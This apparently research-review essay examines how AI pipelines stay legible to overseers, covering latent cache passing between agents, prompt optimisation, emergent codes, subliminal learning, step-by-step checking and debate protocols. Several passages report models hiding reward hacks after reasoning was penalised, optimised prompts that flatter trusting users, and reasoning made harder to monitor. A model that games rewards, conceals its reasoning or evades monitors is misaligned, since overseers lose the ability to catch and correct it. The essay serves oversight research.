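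Explanations do better if they only have to be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. The observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and then predicts its answer to a slightly different question. Davies and Bearman report that the study tested 18 frontier models and found that explanations improve these predictions. A reviewer needs to make similar predictions, such as whether a call would still include a trial that had no placebo arm. The finding is compatible with Young's results, because an explanation can improve predictions in general while omitting the one influence that mattered in a particular case.

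### What separate contexts can and cannot force

Withholding context, as Stuhlmüller proposed, also guards against influences that models don't mention. If a human reviewer has already marked a study "exclude", a designer can leave that mark out of the call's input instead of relying on the model to report the mark's influence.

This works only for information that the call doesn't need. A call that judges whether too many patients dropped out of a trial has to see the paragraph with the figures. The same paragraph might mention that a famous hospital ran the trial, which could make the call's judgment more lenient even if its output discusses only the figures. The designer can remove the hospital's name, but only after thinking to do so, and some text always has to remain.

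Repeated reruns with a different hospital name can show whether the name affects the verdict, regardless of the written reasons, but they don't show the computation inside the call.

### Written reasoning in late 2026

That unseen computation may be growing. Davies and Bearman reviewed what the leading companies had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and can better control what its reasoning contains when asked to reshape or obscure it. Having this ability doesn't mean the model uses it to mislead anyone, but a model would probably need it to do so.

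The trend differs between developers. Google found the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, but still legible and informative. The reasoning was also no easier for the model to control. Anthropic's audits continue to find some unfaithful reasoning in Claude models, though less in the more powerful ones. These are mostly the companies' own evaluations, and they use different methods, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

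The trace of the same pipeline may therefore record less of the work when it runs on a newer model. An older model might have had to write out that 49 of 63 patients is 78% before deciding whether too many had dropped out. A newer one can do the calculation without writing it down. A developer could split the step into smaller ones so that the calculation appears in the trace again, but would have to pay for extra calls that are no longer needed to get the answer.

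Written reasoning can also become hard to read. When OpenAI described a case in which agents had acted against its wishes, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from the subagents' reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume that OpenAI thought readers would struggle with the originals. They recommend checking faithfulness with several different tests, since no single test detects every kind of failure.

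### Models that pass their internal states

Some systems replace the text between agents with numbers. Interlat sends hidden states from one agent to another, and Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS send the key-value cache. As a model processes text, it computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at each layer, and stores them for later use. This cache is roughly the model's working memory of all the text it has processed and generated.

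*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method in which two different models read the same question. A small trained network converts the first model's cache into a form the second can use and merges the two caches. The second model then writes the answer. In one test of general knowledge, a very small model got 35.5% of questions right by itself, 41.0% after reading a written analysis from another small model, and 42.9% with that model's cache instead. The written analysis averaged 80 tokens. Using the cache required none and cut the time per question from about 1.6 seconds to 0.45. Across their main tests, Fu and colleagues report average gains of about 3 to 5 percentage points over text.

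LatentMAS connects a longer chain of agents and needs no extra training. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a version in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all copies of one model, work in turn:

1. The planner reads the question. Instead of choosing a word, it feeds its last hidden state back into itself as the next input, and repeats this for up to 80 steps.
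2. The system places the planner's whole cache in front of the critic's.
3. The critic and the refiner work in the same way, each starting from the cache it inherits.
4. The solver receives the accumulated cache and writes the answer in words.

Across nine benchmarks, this chain was on average 2.8% more accurate than the same four agents exchanging text, and about four times as fast. On one set of competition mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% with both methods, but the chain produced 8,699 tokens, compared with 45,088 when the agents exchanged text.

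An observer would have wanted to read most of the missing tokens. When agents pass text, the trace contains the plan, the critic's objections and the revised plan, whereas with LatentMAS it contains the question, the solver's text and, if the developer stores them, very large arrays of numbers. If the answer is wrong, a reader can't tell whether the plan was bad, the critic missed the problem, or the solver ignored the critic. Fu and colleagues found cases in which the first model had misunderstood something and its cache misled the second. A developer might have been able to point to the false statement in a written message. Fu and colleagues also suggest that passing caches could improve privacy because it exposes less of the content, but this also leaves less for an observer to check.

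LatentMAS has a debug mode that translates the agents' internal states into text. This should help with finding errors, but the next agent never receives that text, so somebody would still have to check that it is faithful to the internal states.

### Testing a message without reading it

An observer can still test whether an unreadable message matters by replacing it. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) replaced the caches given to LatentMAS agents with caches from different questions. If the agents benefit from each other's reasoning about a question, the wrong cache should make their answers worse.

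The first test used a task that the second agent could not solve alone. The first agent saw a list of four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word. The second agent saw only one of the words and had to say which name went with it. When given the first agent's cache for the matching list, an 8-billion-parameter model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a list that didn't contain the answer, it got 23% to 25% right, about what guessing would give. With the cache for another question, it gave that question's answer about 64% of the time. So the cache carries information, and the second agent uses it even when it is misleading.

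The results were very different on ordinary benchmarks, where the second agent could work out the answer alone. With the Qwen3 models, swapping in another question's cache changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points, the gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with one from an unrelated question lowered it by only 0.4. The agent apparently needed a normal-looking cache, but it hardly mattered whether that cache came from its own question. The benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that the agents were sharing useful information.

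Cheng and colleagues also ran the made-up-names test on two other systems. KVComm, which passes on only some of the layers, transferred part of the information. The researchers detected no transfer with the published version of Cache-to-Cache. The test may be harsh for Cache-to-Cache, since both models read the same question during its training and neither had to supply facts that the other lacked.

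The same swap would work in a pipeline that uses text. A developer could give the final call the summary of a different trial and see whether its verdict changed. If it rarely did, the summary had little influence on the verdict, even if it looked sensible in the trace.

### Are such systems in use?

Cache-to-Cache, LatentMAS and KVComm are research systems, and their published tests use fairly small models with public weights. There is no clear public evidence that commercial products pass caches between models instead of text. Online services reuse caches to avoid processing the same text twice, but the text still exists for a person to read.

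Most developers could not adopt the method because they rent models through services that return only text. A cache also generally works only with the model that produced it, unless someone trains a converter. The companies that run the largest models have the necessary access, and their customers might not be able to tell if they used the method. Davies and Bearman note that no frontier model is confirmed to reason in internal states instead of words, though this concerns reasoning within a single model, not messages between models. According to media reports, GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design that lets it do more of its thinking before it writes anything, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Davies and Bearman recommend that companies let qualified outsiders check the relevant details of a model's design, because developers have an incentive to drop the text to save time and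 money.

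## What does tuning a pipeline for results do to its legibility?

A pipeline whose steps exchange plain text can still become harder to understand, because tuning can change how other calls interpret that text. This is partly why Ought wanted people to judge each step by how well it does its own job. Developers can now use software to tune all the steps at once to improve the final score.

### Why the score does not protect the messages

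Suppose a summariser f turns a document x into a message f(x), and a rater g turns that message into an answer g(f(x)). Tuning adjusts f and g to raise the average score of the final answer, without scoring the message itself.

Let r be any way of recoding messages that can be undone, such as swapping the words "yes" and "no". If the summariser applies r and the rater undoes it, then for every document

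g(r⁻¹(r(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

A pipeline in which "yes" means no scores the same as one in which it means yes, because both give the same final answers.

This shows only that the score does not depend on what messages mean. Their meaning will change only if something causes it to, such as a cue that would help the rater but that the summariser is not supposed to pass on.

Here is an invented example. A pipeline rates medical trials as having a high or low risk of bias. The summariser's instructions tell it to leave out who paid for the trial, so that the rating will depend on the methods. The developer tunes both calls to match 100 ratings by human reviewers, who were hard on companies:

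| Who paid | Rated high | Rated low |
|---|---|---|
| A company | 40 | 10 |
| A public body | 10 | 40 |

Before tuning, the pipeline matches the reviewers on 70 of the 100 trials. Rating by funder alone would match them on 80.

The summariser starts some summaries with "This trial" and others with "The trial". By chance, it uses "This" for 52% of the company trials and 48% of the others. If the opening points to the right funder with probability q, a rater that followed it would match the reviewers this often:

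0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

At q = 0.52, following the opening alone gives the right answer 51.2% of the time. That doesn't help in most trials, but it is slightly better than guessing when the summary leaves the rater undecided, provided the reviewers were equally hard on companies in those cases. Once the rater uses the opening to break ties, the score rises if the summariser uses the opening more consistently, which also makes the opening more useful to the rater. When q passes 5/6, following the opening alone beats the original 70%.

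All the summaries would still be accurate, and none would mention money. With separate contexts, the rater would still get all its information about the trial from the message, but some of that information would be encoded in whether the message opened with "This" or "The". To detect this, an observer would have to swap the openings and see whether the ratings changed.

### Tuning the instructions

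The mildest form of tuning changes only the prompts. Developers who write a pipeline in DSPy, a programming framework for language model systems, can have an optimiser rewrite its instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that works roughly like this:

1. It runs the pipeline on a few examples and stores the traces.
2. It gives a language model the current prompt of one step, along with the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages. The model works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
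3. It runs the pipeline again and keeps the new version if the score improves.
4. It picks the next version to work on from those that did best on at least one example, which stops the search from getting stuck on a single approach.

Agrawal and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. These are some of the scores for a small model, Qwen3 8B:

| Task | Untuned | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
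|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average of all six tasks | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Reinforcement learning used 24,000 runs per task and GEPA about 3,900 on average, so the more readable method was also cheaper and usually better.

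The prompts that GEPA produces are easy to read. In one pipeline, the original prompt for writing a second search query was a single line. GEPA replaced it with instructions to look for what the first search missed, because that search often covers only one part of the question. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. But the prompt now contains assumptions about how the earlier step behaves, so a developer who changes that step may have to tune this one again.

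Readable prompts can also reveal bad behaviour that tuning has encouraged. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) used GEPA on three tasks whose scoring they had deliberately made exploitable. In one, simulated users described doubtful ideas, and the scoring rewarded the model for agreeing with trusting users. The optimised prompt told the model to check whether the user was a "skeptic" or a "believer", and to debunk the idea for the first and validate it for the second. Models that learned similar tricks through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning, and very rarely mentioned that they were treating trusting users differently.

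Biddulph and colleagues then deleted the sentences that described the trick. This reduced the cheating and kept most of the legitimate advice, but in a few cases the leftover wording still led the model to cheat. They had chosen tasks in which a model could cheat without reasoning about it, which favoured the prompts in this comparison. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so a developer who needs the best score may have to give up some legibility.

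### Readable prompts with unexpected effects

A person may understand every sentence of a prompt and still fail to predict its effect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that made a model worse. The resulting text, which included remarks that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition problems from 76% to 10%. The model ended most of its replies with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

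Testing a tuned prompt on another model can help show whether it works because of its meaning. Sound advice should help both models, while a prompt that relies on a quirk of one probably won't help the other. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts tuned for Qwen3 8B, its average score rose by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts tuned for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

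*Beyond the Answer* (Pandey, Ye and Li, 2026) found less transfer. It used a simplified version of GEPA to tune prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2, and the prompts roughly doubled in length as they gained specific advice. On algebra proofs, DeepSeek scored 100% with the tuned prompt and 97.2% with a careful handwritten one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50.0% with the tuned prompt and 52.8% with the handwritten one. But these percentages are consistent with only 36 questions per test, which would make each gap a single question. The six-task comparison is stronger evidence, and it suggests that much of what GEPA writes is ordinary good advice.

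A developer also can't tell from the final prompt how the optimiser arrived at it. Liu, Xia and colleagues write in *Reflection in the Dark* that GEPA doesn't label its edits with the problem each was meant to fix. When GEPA started from a defective prompt on school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. In their alternative, one agent proposes labelled explanations for the failures and another rewrites the prompt to address each one separately, so a developer can see why each change was made.

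### Why some optimisers write gibberish

Other optimisers search directly for whatever string of tokens makes a desired answer most likely. The prompts they find tend to look garbled to people but still steer the model. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) set out to explain this. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace the garbling to the search problem itself, because many different prompts can produce the same answer and nothing in the search favours readable ones.

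Their remedy is to ask which prompts are probable given the answer. By Bayes's rule,

P(prompt | answer) ∝ P(answer | prompt) × P(prompt)

The last factor is small for strings that nobody would write, so gibberish needs a much larger advantage to be chosen. Some reported prompts are both effective and readable. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) similarly argues that prompts made of trained numbers instead of words need an explicit training incentive if people are to understand them.

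GEPA has no such term in its score. But a language model writes all its candidate prompts, so they start out as ordinary prose. Biddulph and colleagues never saw GEPA produce a completely unreadable prompt, and they expect this to continue unless someone trains the prompt-writing model to produce illegible ones.

### Training agents together

Agents trained together by reinforcement learning for a shared reward can develop their own code, a process called emergent communication. Kottur and colleagues demonstrated this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), using small networks that began with no language. One agent saw an object's shape, colour and style, each with four possible values, and the other had to work out two of these properties by exchanging symbols with it. Most of the codes they invented earned nearly perfect rewards but were not interpretable.

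With a large enough vocabulary, such agents can give each of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 objects its own symbol. This is efficient because one symbol replaces three words, but an outsider can't read the code without the full list, and the code can't describe a combination the agents have never seen. A code with separate words for shapes, colours and styles needs only 12 symbols and covers every combination. Efficiency and readability therefore don't always conflict, but the researchers got codes more like this one only when they restricted the vocabulary and took away one agent's memory.

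*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes emergent communication in an imagined scenario where AI agents run an electricity grid. The scenario is a reason to look for such communication, but it isn't evidence that it has happened in a real grid.

Language models, by contrast, have already learned from vast amounts of human text, so they can communicate in ordinary English from the start of training. If only one agent began using a private code, the other would misunderstand it and the score would usually fall. Small changes that help immediately, like the tie-breaker in the invented example, do not face this obstacle. During training, developers also often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which helps keep its language ordinary.

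This tendency has limits, as the mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning showed. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language and reported that the reward slightly lowered performance, which is a small but direct measurement of a tradeoff between readability and performance.

There is little public evidence about groups of language models trained together. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, reinforcement learning on the final scores of whole pipelines raised the average by 3.7 points, but those scores don't show whether the messages between steps kept their meaning. Researchers could test this by giving messages from before and after tuning to both a tuned and an untuned copy of the next step, then comparing the answers. If only the tuned copy does better with the new messages, the two steps may have developed a private convention, although the tuned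 copy may just have become better at its job.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Tuning can also act on the intermediate text directly. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted by Cheng, 2026, on the forum LessWrong). Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

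During training, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%. But solutions with the characteristics of hacks became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures can be roughly combined, on the assumption that hacks increased as much as the solutions that looked like them:

| For every 100 hacks at the start | Start | End |
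|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed hacks fell by only about a tenth. The model seems to have used far fewer incriminating words even when it mentioned a hack. A developer who monitored the run by counting such words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

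Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning from the scoring, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline, although it is only one comparison between small runs. It is also some reassurance about ordinary tuning for results, because the pressure to score well in that run did not make the model stop mentioning its hacks.

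Other developers have faced the same issue. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, has a section on reasoning that Anthropic exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot". Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* says the company is preparing in case it can no longer monitor written reasoning. It would then expect to rely more on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if a model tries to get around them.

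A pipeline developer can easily create the same pressure without touching a model's private reasoning. In one of Biddulph and colleagues' tasks, a model built chains of related words and then criticised its own work, and another model read the criticism and graded the chain. Mentioning a flaw could lead the grader to reject a link, so the scoring rewarded criticism that confidently declared everything correct. The same structure exists in any pipeline where one call reports problems and a later call marks the work down for them. The reports are useful to a human reader only as long as nobody trains the model that writes them on the resulting scores.

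### Training one model on another's output

Developers often use a large model's outputs to train a smaller one to do the same step more cheaply. They can first read this training data and remove anything undesirable, but the smaller model may still pick up unwanted traits. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection to that trait.

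In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded replies containing anything except numbers and separators, then trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. They then asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was. In one set of runs with a Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

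A person could read all of those lists and find nothing about wolves. The information is in slight differences between the numbers the teacher generated and those the student would have generated.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally requires the teacher and student to share the same base model, and they gave a mathematical reason. When two models start from the same weights and one is changed slightly, a small training step towards imitating its outputs on any subject tends to move the other model's weights in the same direction. In a model with different starting weights, learning to produce the same numbers has no such link to a preference for wolves.

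The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of medium size, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the short instruction at the start of each training example. When they removed that instruction before asking about animals, the share for wolves was 12.9%. They found no effect with Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but they used a training service whose method is not public, so it is hard to say how far these limits apply there.

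These experiments concern training and do not show that a call picks up another call's preferences by reading its numbers during a run. Subliminal learning is therefore not much of a worry in a pipeline that nobody has tuned. A developer who trains one step on another's outputs can reduce the risk by choosing a student with a different base model. The developer can also test the student on questions unrelated to its job, since reading the training data would not reveal an inherited trait.

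## Can every step pass inspection while the conclusion is wrong?

A reviewer can approve every step in a pipeline and still approve a wrong conclusion, even if every message means what it appears to mean. Sometimes every step is correct and the problem is how they combine, as with the back door in the invoice pipeline. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) explains that a harmful whole can also be split into parts that look harmless alone. Reviewers therefore need the record of all the steps together. Perhaps more often, one of the steps is wrong and its checker misses the mistake.

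### A hundred steps and one missed flaw

Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 steps, all of which must be right. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that its checker misses, the chance of at least one such flaw is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To bring this down to 5%, the rate per step would have to fall to about 1 in 2,000.

Checking each step more than once helps less when the checkers miss the same flaws. Suppose 5% of steps contain a flaw and a checker misses a fifth of the flaws, which gives the 1% above. A second, independent checker would miss only a fifth of what the first missed. But copies of one model learned from the same data, so they may well miss the same flaws. In the last column of this table, every copy misses the same 15% of flaws and a few others independently, for a total of a fifth each.

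| Checkers per step | Chance of a missed flaw, independent checkers | Chance of a missed flaw, copies with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 18% | 54% |
| 3 | 4% | 53% |

The 15% is invented, and the real overlap would depend on the model and the task. But any shared blind spot limits how far extra copies can reduce the risk. A different model, a piece of code or a person would help more if they miss different things from the copies.

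When flaws are correlated across steps, fewer runs contain them, but they can be harder to detect. Suppose the average is still 1%, but all the missed flaws occur in one run out of ten, where the model has misunderstood something basic and 10% of the steps are wrong. Then only about 10% of runs contain a missed flaw, instead of 63%. Each of those runs has about ten flaws, though, and because they come from one misunderstanding, they may agree with one another, so a reader looking for contradictions might not find any.

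These calculations all assume that one bad step makes the conclusion wrong. But the placebo pipeline's second branch reached the right answer despite the mistake about the bottles.

### Judges who each saw one step

Step-by-step checking can also fail because the checker lacks context. Ought (2020) tested this kind of checking with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then argued for it using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotations to rebut each step.

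Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The step might be one subclaim with its quotations, or the main claim with its subclaims, in which case the judge had to assume the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
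|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

So the judges could screen out nearly all the false claims only by also rejecting more than half of the true ones. Even this somewhat overstates how well the judges did, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, separately for each row. Under a rule that passed a step if roughly three quarters of its judges rated it above 50%, the method with subclaims accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones.

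In eight of those nine false acceptances, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One argument claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement was reaching the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. Rebuttals had to be quotations, so the second expert couldn't point out that the evidence was missing.

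In another case, a step claimed that a film's activists were in high school, based on quotations that called them "rich kids" and "brats". The full review showed that they were older (one was a college graduate), but only through remarks scattered across a text that could be up to 5,000 characters long, while a rebuttal was limited to 200. A judge who accepted the step was reasoning sensibly from the evidence provided. Better judges would not prevent this kind of error, because it comes from withholding context.

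More judges would probably not have helped much either. The nine false claims could pass only if most of the judges who checked each step accepted it, so the judges were largely making the same mistake. On other steps, they disagreed widely.

Conversely, some true claims failed because the evidence for them was spread across a passage. One review conveyed that a film was good through a whole paragraph describing its scenes, but never said so outright. No single sentence was strong evidence, so a small argument made of short quotations was not convincing.

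The experiment was small and exploratory. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and arguments, and the results do not show that two layers of argument work better than one. The experiment is also a poor guide to how accurately a current model would judge such steps. Ought also tried factored cognition on programming puzzles in a collaborative experiment called relay programming, but its summary of that project includes no results.

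### Flaws that nobody can find

Someone who had read the film reviews could explain what was wrong with the bad arguments. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a harder case in 2020, while testing a proposal called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less informed human judge decides which answer is right. The full argument may be far too long to read, so the debaters pick one disputed claim, split it into smaller ones, pick one of those, and continue until they reach something the judge can settle.

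The tests used people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes how the researchers found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make claims that were each correct but misleading together, so the researchers let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. A debater could also use a vague statement in one sense in one part of the argument and in another sense elsewhere. To counter this, the researchers proposed saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it made a statement. The opponent could question the copy, which would not know which part of the argument was now in dispute.

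They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is long and reaches a wrong conclusion, but only a few of its steps are flawed. Both debaters may know that the argument has a flaw, but neither knows where it is, not even the one who made the argument.

Their simplest illustration concerns prime numbers, and a small number shows how it works. Take the false claim that 8,051 is prime. There are quick tests that show a number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose that one debater has run such a test and the other argues as follows:

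1. 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 45.
2. It has no factor from 46 to 89.
3. If it had any factors, one of them would be 89 or less, so it is prime.

One of the first two steps must be false, but the test doesn't show which. The debaters can keep halving the ranges until they reach a claim such as "8,051 is not divisible by 61", which the judge can check with one division. Of the 88 such claims, only the one about 83 is false, because 83 × 97 = 8,051.

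Anyone can do 88 divisions, but Barnes and Christiano's example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. The list of possible factors would have more than 10³⁰⁰ entries, and there is no known practical way to find the one that works. At every split, the honest debater must choose a half without knowing which contains the flaw. A debater who could choose correctly every time could factor the number. One who chooses at random will almost certainly end at a true claim, and the judge will see a dishonest argument pass its check.

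The method also works beyond factoring. To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick a relevant statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater can split each of these in a similar way, using new uncertain statements. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

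The judge also can't reject every argument whose opponent says, "There is a mistake, but I don't know where", because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that was entirely correct. Checking steps may not reveal which argument is flawed, since almost every step in the flawed one is right too. With prime numbers, an honest debater might persuade the judge that proving a test correct is much easier than finding factors, so a flaw in the proof would have been found. Barnes and Christiano thought their physics arguments had no similar difference that would help the judge. An expert may also be right because of intuitions built from many examples, which are hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

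If there is enough time to check every step, the debaters can write out the whole argument and don't need recursion. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong, either because the argument is short or because only many flaws could make it wrong.

They reported that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The evidence that such arguments can defeat a lay judge is therefore stronger than the evidence that an equally skilled physicist could not find the flaws.

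A pipeline can have the same problem. A reply in Barnes and Christiano's discussion describes it for iterated amplification, where a task may be split into questions that include some the model cannot answer. People can't always tell this from a good decomposition unless they unpack the entire tree. It could presumably happen without dishonesty, if a planner produced reasonable-sounding subquestions and the calls below it returned overconfident answers. Reading the wiring exposed the back door in the invoice pipeline, but here an observer could have access to the whole argument and still not know where it goes wrong.

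### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply is a form of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two AI systems different jobs. In outline, the debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely a "yes" is to be correct. The prover earns a starting reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimate agrees with its answer.
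2. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim, until a person judges the last one.

In each round, the prover gains an amount equal to the estimator's error if it correctly named the error's direction, and loses that amount otherwise. The stakes rise each round, so an estimator that gives dishonest estimates early on cannot make a net gain once the person's judgment exposes them.

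Now suppose that a wrong answer rests on ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither system has any idea which. The estimator can say just that. It gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance at all, and these are consistent because it expects exactly one failure. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

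0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

So a prover gains nothing, on average, by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself. The flaw stays hidden, but the estimator no longer needs to find it to win.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a prover in this protocol can secure a certain minimum reward, whatever the estimator does, if it is right, can answer all its own subclaims and has a suitably stable argument. They also proved that if the prover is often wrong, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average reward below that minimum, even if the arguments are obfuscated. Training should therefore favour correct answers, provided that it reaches the theory's equilibrium, where the estimator has adapted fully to the prover.

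The guarantee concerns averages over many questions, so any particular debate can still come out wrong. "Comparable" computing power also depends on splitting each claim into only a few parts, because the bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim.

The protocol needs stable arguments because an estimator could use the same tactic against a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true but the estimator insists that one is false, it can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can say that 90% is too low, but collects only 0.1 each time, so the estimator is penalized little for being completely wrong about the conclusion.

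Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. In the last example, errors of 0.1 were enough to reverse the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 10. The lower ρ is, the harder it is for small errors to add up to a large one. A prover with only an unstable argument loses even when its answer is right. This rule is cautious, but it excludes a lot of careful reasoning, including most long proofs. For those, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring formal proofs that a machine can check.

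The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three other researchers found and corrected the error and are coauthors of the July 2026 version. Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. That seems fair, since the protocol does not accept fragile arguments and provides no way to check them.

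### How many checks an argument needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later simplified the protocol. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, and if the objection is correct, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that reflect how much depends on each, and the debate continues there. A false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds of splitting, so about ρᵈ debates are likely to catch it. This holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does.

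Two of their examples are hypothetical cases where the majority finding of the 99 published studies decides a question. The last column adds the chance that ten random checks would find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong with the fewest possible flaws.

| Argument | Mistakes needed to overturn it | ρ | Ten checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies agree, and the majority decides | 17 of the 66 | about 4 | 96% |
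| 50 of 99 studies agree, and the majority decides | 1 of the 50 | 50 | 20% |
| 100 steps, all of which must be right | 1 of the 100 | 100 | 10% |

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if its only information about whether steps are correct comes from querying a judge. For the argument in the last row, a checker needs at least 80 checks to be right at least 90% of the time, even if it has access to the entire argument and an honest assistant. Doing better would require more information about the steps, such as which kinds tend to fail.

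This is a reason for pipeline developers to prefer conclusions supported by several lines of evidence over those that depend on a single long chain. A shared blind spot threatens such a design less than it may seem to. If one model misread 17 studies in the same way, random checks would soon find one of the mistakes, provided the checker did not share the blind spot.

### Trying it with language models

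Recent experiments give some support to debate in general. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy on code, logic and mathematics. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and the judge hears no opponent. Debate was better when the judge was above a certain level of ability, for example when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged.

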